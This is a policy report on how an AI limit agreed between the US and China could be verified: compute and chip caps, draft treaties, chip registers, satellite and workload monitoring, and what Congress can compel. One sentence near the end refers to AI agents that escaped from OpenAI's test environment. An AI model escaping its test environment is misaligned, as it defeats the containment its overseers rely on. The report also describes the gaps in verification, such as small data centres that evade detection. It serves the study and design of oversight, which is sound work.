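If the United States offered to ease its chip controls in return for a Chinese limit on AI, it would need to know whether China was keeping to the limit. The senators' letter and the Liccardo–Kiley bill both call for verification but leave the methods to negotiators and experts. Some methods are ready now, while others exist only as designs. How well a limit could be checked depends largely on what it restricts.

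### What a limit could restrict

Most proposals restrict training compute, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to *verification of frontier ai* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Inspectors would estimate the compute used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, then compare the result with the developer's declaration.

The developer could dispute the inspectors' total. Chips do more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers, so the two sides might count the same run differently. The developer might also say that it was using half the chips to answer customers' questions, or that it was only adjusting an older model. Inspectors could settle some of these arguments by rerunning part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.

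A limit on the number of chips is simpler to check, since inspectors can compare serial numbers in the racks with a list. Officials already have some practice with this kind of rule. The American rule on H200 sales to China requires an outside laboratory to confirm the chips' technical capabilities before they ship, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026). Disputes would mostly be about equivalence, such as how many Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip, or whether two linked buildings count as one cluster. But a chip count does not show what the owner does with the chips, so a cap low enough to prevent frontier training would also restrict companies that only run existing models.

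Governments mainly care about what a model can do, so they might prefer to limit its capabilities directly. Inspectors would test the model, for example on planning a cyberattack, and compare its scores with an agreed maximum. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would also prefer this kind of limit. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes limiting compute instead, because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Inspectors would therefore find a breach only once the dangerous model existed. A developer could also contest the test conditions. Even a low score is weak evidence of safety, because someone may later find a better way to prompt the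 same model.

The last option is to limit how far AI systems may automate AI research. Inspectors would read code, experiment logs and records of who planned each piece of work. A developer could claim that a researcher had the idea and the model only wrote the code, which would often be hard to disprove. Both countries recognise the risk of automated research. China's voluntary safety framework lists self-improving models as a risk, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Checking such a limit would probably require an outside evaluator with a continuing role inside the laboratory while it develops a model. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services, but no outside evaluator has such a role in a Chinese laboratory.

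Compute and chips are the easiest things to check, but they are only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk, which seems a sensible use for them.

### Draft treaties

Researchers have written several complete drafts of a treaty. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight later proposals, four of which set a numerical limit on training compute. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. These limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, so the drafters evidently disagree about which models are dangerous or how much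 margin to leave.

Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than some existing models used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing, after seeing the training code and data.

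Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Those 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so the drafters think smaller groups can go unmonitored.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could order a short-notice inspection if the explanation did not satisfy it, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

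The veto over inspections is a serious weakness, because either government could use it to block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. No country has ever requested one, however, so even a strong right to inspect may go unused.

As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including those of members that break the rules. The United States and China seem unlikely to sign an agreement that allows this. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they outline stages leading up to it, starting with joint declarations and information exchanges.

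### Finding the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Other countries could compare the register with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider new chips fairly easy to track because so few companies make them or their parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. But China is building its own supply chain, and foreigners would need access to Chinese factories to track the chips made there.

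Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch has matched just 15 per cent of them to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

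The Megaspeed case suggests that this work can be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore company in 2024 and made on-site checks with local police, but American agencies were still investigating in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The November rule on rented chips could help with a register, because it requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users.

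Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly from their cooling equipment. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software recognised every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four that used less. This threshold comes from that single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government deliberately hiding its data centres could keep sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips secret.

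Electricity records can support the satellite evidence if the other country shares them. A data centre uses a lot of power steadily all day, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors could therefore use the records to choose which sites to inspect, but not to confirm that a site is a data centre.

### Seeing what the chips do

Neither a satellite image nor a register shows whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. On-site inspection can reveal more, and it is the most mature tool available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think governments could start immediately by letting foreign inspectors count chips and install cameras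 to make sure none are removed.

Inspectors could also check the cables that connect a data centre's chips. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one. A data centre with only slow connections between its chips can therefore run models for customers but is poorly suited to large-scale training, according to Scher and colleagues. This check is attractive because the cables are visible, though new training methods could weaken the distinction.

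Another approach is to measure the electric current each chip draws, which varies with the kind of work it does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether such measurements match the work an operator has declared. The measurements come from one type of Nvidia chip, so researchers would have to repeat them on other chips, including Chinese ones, before the two governments could rely on the method.

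Chips could also report information about themselves, most easily their location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, which is precise enough to tell a data centre in Malaysia from one in Shanghai. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also suggests that countries could test such tools on export controls before they need them for an agreement. Nvidia's new tracking software for some foreign customers may be an early trial.

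It is much harder for a chip to report reliably what it is calculating. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop hardware that could withstand interference by a capable government. Each government would also have to trust reports from chips designed by the other country's companies. For the next few years, then, checking a limit on training would depend mostly on people in data centres.

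### Tests and witnesses

The two governments could test models together or compare results, which would go further than the exchange of test methods that Bessent expects. They could build on the work of CAISI, which had carried out about 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*.

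To check a limit, inspectors would need to confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses, without getting a copy of it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts that basic techniques for this will be available soon, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. It also says AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Governments can therefore use shared tests to learn from each other, but the tests are not yet good enough to support an accusation that a country broke a treaty.

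People who work in the laboratories may be the best source on secret projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A reward might tempt an employee in Hangzhou less than one in California, because the employee in Hangzhou would first have to leave China.

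Interviewing researchers is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI. Governments could also place permanent auditors in the leading laboratories, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. But Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time an agreement takes effect, and they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. He thinks, though, that closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

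Research restrictions are hard to check because the work often needs little equipment. Scher cites an investigation which found that developers produced about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need large clusters to find out which ones matter. A legal ban would also deter most scientists and investors. Scher guesses that it would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

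### A training run in numbers

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly what an H100 achieves, the company needs

5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000 chips

The chips use about 200 MW at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, which is 20 times the power use of the smallest site that satellites can reliably spot. The chance of finding such a site should therefore be at least the 43 per cent that the earlier two-country example required, although inspectors would still have to show that the company was training a model there.

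Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability because their methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, the company could match its original model after two years with a ninth of the compute, or about 16,000 chips and 23 MW. After three years it would need 5,400 chips and less than 8 MW, which is below the size that satellites can reliably find.

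Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows how much compute the same capability would need two years later across that range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
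| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 44,000 | 62 MW |
| 3 times | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,200 | 7 MW |

The run would stay above 10 MW for about five years at the slow rate and less than two at the fast rate. Even this range may be too narrow, because it describes past language models, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's models, may alone have cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones, so an average rate may be misleading for either.

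A fixed threshold therefore gets weaker over time. If governments banned runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP and never changed the figure, a company could stay just under it two years later and still train a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the ban began. If governments lowered the threshold each year to keep the same capability out of reach, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres. If one owner could gather the million or so chips that nobody can trace, they would be enough for about seven runs at the original threshold, or more than 60 runs of equivalent capability two years later.

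Most drafters recognize that a fixed threshold goes out of date as efficiency improves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one proposal in which member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold could still be out of date by a factor of three by the next meeting. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. It would also try to slow the efficiency gains by banning the research that produces them, though inspectors would find this ban harder to check than any other part of the draft.

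### What arms control could count

The senators who wrote to Trump cited US–Soviet nuclear agreements, which relied heavily on counting large objects. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could see. The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Inspectors could not watch every warhead, so the treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and allowed spot checks.

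A treaty could limit AI chips much as arms treaties limit missiles, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories. But unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model without looking any different from outside. A trained model is a file that people can copy as often as they like, and no treaty could count the copies. Better training methods would give inspectors even less to count, because they are ideas.

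Inspectors who estimate the size of an AI training run from chips, power and time could face disputes like those over the 1974 US–Soviet treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Neither side could measure the other's explosions directly, so each estimated their size from seismic waves. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, but some American seismologists thought the estimates behind the accusation were too high. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Joint measurements of a known training run might help settle similar disputes over AI.

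START also took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. Researchers hope that AI verification can go faster. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford concluded that governments could check rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing new monitoring hardware. The engineering seems plausible, but no government has announced an effort on the necessary scale.

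Delay also matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because the number of chips needed for a given training run falls as efficiency improves. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used the same yardstick for one bomb, 8 kilograms of plutonium, since the 1970s. If AI efficiency kept tripling for five years, the example run would need only about 600 chips. Few researchers would extrapolate that far with confidence, but the trend is a good reason to begin with inspectors and chip counts rather than wait for better technology.

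### Protecting secrets

Inspectors could learn a lot that is unrelated to compliance. A rival might learn from the training code how to build a better model, and the data centre might also hold customers' medical records or run software for an intelligence agency. Companies and armed forces in both countries would therefore resist inspection even if they meant to obey the limit.

The MIRI draft includes rules to limit what inspectors can take away. They would review code and data on site under supervision and could not remove storage devices. The inspected country would have to approve the team for short-notice inspections. Military and other sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. These rules would prevent bulk copying, but an inspector who understands a new training method could still remember it, and a few such ideas may be worth more than the data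 on a stolen hard drive.

A better method would show inspectors less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The devices would record a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data contain. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular hash and have them checked at a secure facility. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, though a device that two rival governments would accept would need much more testing.

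Someone would still have to run that secure facility. The Oxford researchers suggest a data centre that both sides have verified, so that neither has to send its secrets to a building the other controls. The two countries could usefully build one together even before they agreed on a limit, since doing so would not commit either of them to slowing down.

Another method, from cryptography, lets a company prove mathematically that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the details. These zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on trusting anyone's hardware, but they take a lot of computation, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Secure areas inside chips are much faster, but users have to trust the manufacturer. Statistical checks that need less computation can show that a declaration is probably true, and two governments might accept that if several independent checks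 agreed.

None of these techniques would hide where the chips are. A full register would give each government the addresses of the other's most valuable computers. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips, because they are then easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Generals in both countries would probably see the register as a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missiles under START, but by then each already had good satellite pictures of the other's silos. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, so governments would reveal little by declaring those first.

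## What Congress can and cannot compel

An agreement between Trump and Xi would not by itself let foreign inspectors enter a data centre in Virginia. The company that owns it would have to consent, or a law would have to require it to admit them, so a president who wanted real limits would need Congress. Congress would depend even more on the president to get limits, since only he can negotiate for the United States. An incident channel needs much less than inspections do, because two governments can open one by assigning staff and exchanging contact details.

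### Four kinds of commitment

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between governments, but in American law the term covers only agreements that go to the Senate. American law recognises two other kinds of binding agreement, as well as political commitments, which are not binding.

| Form | Who decides in Washington | How firmly it binds | How a later president can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
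| Treaty | The president, with two thirds of the senators present | Binding between governments; sometimes also enforceable in American courts | By giving the notice the treaty requires, in practice without a vote |
| Agreement approved by both houses | The president, with a majority in each house | Equally binding between governments, and backed by an ordinary law | By giving notice, though the law stays until Congress repeals it |
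| Agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Equally binding between governments, but with little force over private companies | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | The president | Not legally binding | At any time |

The two-thirds vote makes a treaty hard to enter, but leaving one is easier. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 without asking Congress. Chinese negotiators who want a promise that outlasts Trump would therefore gain less from a treaty than they might expect, although abandoning a treaty would probably do a president more political damage than abandoning a less formal agreement.

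Limits on weapons have usually gone through Congress in some form. Both houses approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by an ordinary vote. Under a 1961 law, the executive may not commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a new law. Nobody has tested whether a frontier model counts as an armament. The argument that it does would be strongest if a cap also covered the Pentagon's own models.

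In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president cannot turn an international obligation into domestic law by himself. Trump can use export controls against a company, as he did in June, but no existing statute clearly lets him cap the compute that an American company uses at home. A limit on training would almost certainly have to pass both houses of Congress before it could bind OpenAI or Anthropic, whatever form the agreement with China took.

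The 2026 understandings with China belong in the bottom row of the table because neither government's September list reads like a legal obligation and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no published text. Trump could make the incident channel a binding agreement without a vote in Congress, much as President John F. Kennedy's government did with the Moscow hotline in 1963.

### The votes

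Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November, counting two independents who vote with them, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026). They also won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, and Republicans won at least 173, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races were still undecided at the start of December. Minnesota was due to certify a recount on 8 December and Louisiana had two runoffs scheduled for 12 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

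The next table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote the same way.

| Step | House votes | Senate votes | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a treaty | None | 67 | 11 senators |
| Pass a law that the president will sign | 218 | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 4 senators |
| Pass a law over his veto | 290 | 67 | 11 senators and up to 31 representatives |

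If Democrats won all three open seats, they would need 28 Republican representatives instead of 31 to override a veto. Absences could change the Senate figures too. If ten Republicans missed a treaty vote, 60 of the 90 senators present could approve the treaty, and only four of those 60 would have to be Republicans.

Democratic unity is the weaker assumption. Van Hollen's letter asking Trump to negotiate with Xi had 17 signatures when Democrats held 47 seats. Some senators who did not sign would presumably vote for an agreement, but several of the new senators come from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas. A treaty would therefore need at least 11 Republican votes and could easily need more.

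In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who wants to slow the AI race, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. But he doubts that Congress could override a veto of any rule strict enough to be useful. Van Hollen has suggested considering changing the Senate's rules to make Democratic priorities easier to pass. That could remove the need for 60 votes, but not the two-thirds vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty or a veto override.

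Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times. He sounded more flexible on 1 December, when he said both sides wanted to make deals and reminded reporters that "we have the power of veto", WPXI's *The Latest* reported. Healthcare was his first example of a possible deal.

### Why an order to negotiate may fail

If Democrats passed a law telling the Secretary of State to negotiate a limit on AI with China, a president who disagreed would have a respectable constitutional argument for ignoring it. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) that the president "alone negotiates" and that Congress cannot intrude. The Court didn't need to say this to decide the case, which concerned arms sales, and many scholars think the opinion exaggerated presidential power. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court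 declined to endorse the earlier opinion's broadest claims, but it repeated that only the president can negotiate treaties, so this part of the doctrine looks secure.

Courts may refuse to enforce an order from Congress to negotiate, as a dispute over sea turtles shows. In 1989 Congress told the Secretary of State to begin negotiations on protecting turtles from shrimp nets, and banned shrimp imports from countries without protections comparable to America's. Conservation groups sued to enforce the law. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to order any negotiations because that would invade the president's powers, but in 1995 another court ordered the government to apply the import ban worldwide. A number of exporting countries started requiring nets that let turtles escape, while others complained to the World Trade Organization.

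Congress has clear power over foreign commerce, so it can make access to American chips depend on another country's safety rules, as Sanders's data-centre bill would. But it cannot make a diplomat bargain in good faith, and even a president who accepted an order to negotiate could satisfy it with one fruitless meeting.

Congress has also had trouble stopping diplomacy. In 2011 the director of the White House science office took part in talks with Chinese officials despite the new Wolf Amendment. The Justice Department advised that the amendment was unconstitutional where it restricted diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks, but the finding had little consequence. Presidents of both parties have defended their control over diplomacy, so a Democratic successor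 to Trump might also resist an order to negotiate.

In trade policy, Congress has at times used a gentler method, setting negotiating objectives and promising a quick vote, without amendments, on any agreement that a president reached while following them. A similar arrangement for AI would help a president who wanted a deal with China but worried that the Senate would demand changes to it, though it would not persuade a president who did not want one.

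### What Congress can do without a willing negotiator

The most encouraging precedent for supporters of a limit on AI is a 1992 law on nuclear testing. In it, Congress halted American tests for nine months, capped their number after that, and banned them from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt. With an election a month away, he signed it because it was part of a spending bill that also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

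Congress could attach an AI limit to a bill the president wants, as it did with the nuclear testing ban, and include a similar clause that frees the United States if others do not hold back. But the testing clause referred to any foreign country, so India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998 lifted the legal ban although neither Russia nor China had broken its own moratorium. An AI limit with the same wording could lapse because of one large training run in a third country.

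The bigger difference is that the government tested bombs with public money, which Congress could withhold, while AI companies train models with private money. Congress would have to pass a law forbidding the training or use the money it does control, for example by barring agencies from buying models from companies that refuse an audit. Such a rule would influence companies that want government contracts but would not stop them from training any model.

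Wiblin argues that presidents find it hard to veto bills that fund the government or the armed forces. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. But members of both parties wanted that bill, and some might be less willing to override a veto if a future bill included a limit on AI.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). A bill from Representative Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. In the same session, the House Science Committee agreed by voice vote that CAISI should assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Those assessments would help prepare for a limit on automated research.

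The administration might not spend the money as Congress intends. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat poised to chair the committee, complains that science agencies have withheld funds Congress told them to spend. She wants language "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. For CAISI, such language could name the tests it must develop and the date by which it must publish them.

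The monthly updates in the Liccardo–Kiley bill would build on an existing reporting duty. Since 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of important non-binding arrangements with other governments, as well as binding agreements. The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can make an arrangement subject to this rule by asking about it in writing. Meeks could therefore request any text of the arrangement for the incident channel. The rule exempts arrangements made under the Pentagon's authority, which could give officials a reason to withhold anything on military AI. If Trump and Xi wrote nothing down in Shenzhen, there may be no text to send.

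Congress has the most freedom when it holds hearings, because a committee needs neither the president's signature nor a two-thirds vote. On the main House investigative committees, the chair can usually issue a subpoena after consulting the senior minority member, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Wiblin suggests asking the leading companies under oath which models they are training and how much compute they use. Negotiators would need this information to set a sensible cap, and the government currently has no general right to it.

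Officials are harder to question than companies, because they can claim executive privilege. The White House counsel has warned Robert Garcia, the likely chair of the House Oversight Committee, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality", according to *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (The Rio Times, 2026). If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. Congress can also sue to enforce the subpoena, but the case can take longer than the two years before the next election.

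A law that removes legal barriers to talks between American and Chinese experts avoids most of the constitutional problems, because it permits private conduct and gives no orders to diplomats. It still needs Trump's signature, but he might find it fairly easy to sign because he has agreed to an official dialogue himself.

**Domestic standards.** Congress can require American developers to test models, report incidents and submit to audits, and it can write these rules so that other countries could adopt them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's test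 environment.

Such a law depends on the president to enforce it, and he might not. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement for the rest of the year. A statute that leaves every decision to the Commerce Secretary could go unenforced in the same way. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general or injured companies sue, which is one reason the argument over state laws matters.

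### The attempt to legislate before January

According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte said House Republicans hope to pass a federal AI law before they lose their majority on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti refers only to a bill from the summer, but its description, which includes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, fits the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Under that draft, federal rules would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft later grew into the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

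As introduced, the act would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not accepted her changes by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards, Broadband Breakfast reported.

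The Republicans' chances look poor. They hold 53 Senate seats until January, so they need at least seven Democrats to end debate, and those Democrats can get a better bill by waiting a few weeks. The Senate has also rejected the idea before, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill.

Companies reasonably complain about having to obey many different state laws. But diplomacy with China would be much the same whether federal rules set a floor, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which they could not. American negotiators could offer Beijing the federal standard in either case, and under a floor California could still require more. A ceiling would matter if the federal rules were weak or Trump did not enforce them, because states could not fill the gap.

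### Plans for the new Congress

Every unfinished bill expires on 3 January, so the sponsors of the Liccardo–Kiley and Sanders–Casar bills would have to reintroduce them. Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill to ban self-improving models until safeguards exist, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed a ban on superintelligence and self-improving AI, according to Crowell & Moring.

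The incoming leaders have been more cautious. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI. Some future committee chairs have since lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The House would decide in the rules it adopts in January. In the Senate, Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House, but lost the leadership election to Schumer 38–12 on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

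Such a committee would help with policy on China because it could consider export controls and treaties together. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls and the Foreign Relations Committee handles treaties, so neither covers all of a deal that trades chips for a verified limit on AI development. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents quickly and brief Congress on them, but a caucus has no subpoena power.

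Jeffries and Schumer have said much more about chips than about talks. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The Democrats' plan for their first 100 days focuses on the cost of living and oversight of the administration, and neither leader appears to have made an AI agreement with Beijing a priority.

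The committee chairs may do more. Cantwell, who signed Van Hollen's letter and later proposed a crisis hotline with Beijing, is likely to run the Senate Commerce Committee. Meeks would normally chair House Foreign Affairs. Any treaty would go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, is leaving the Senate. At the end of November, nobody had announced who would lead that committee.
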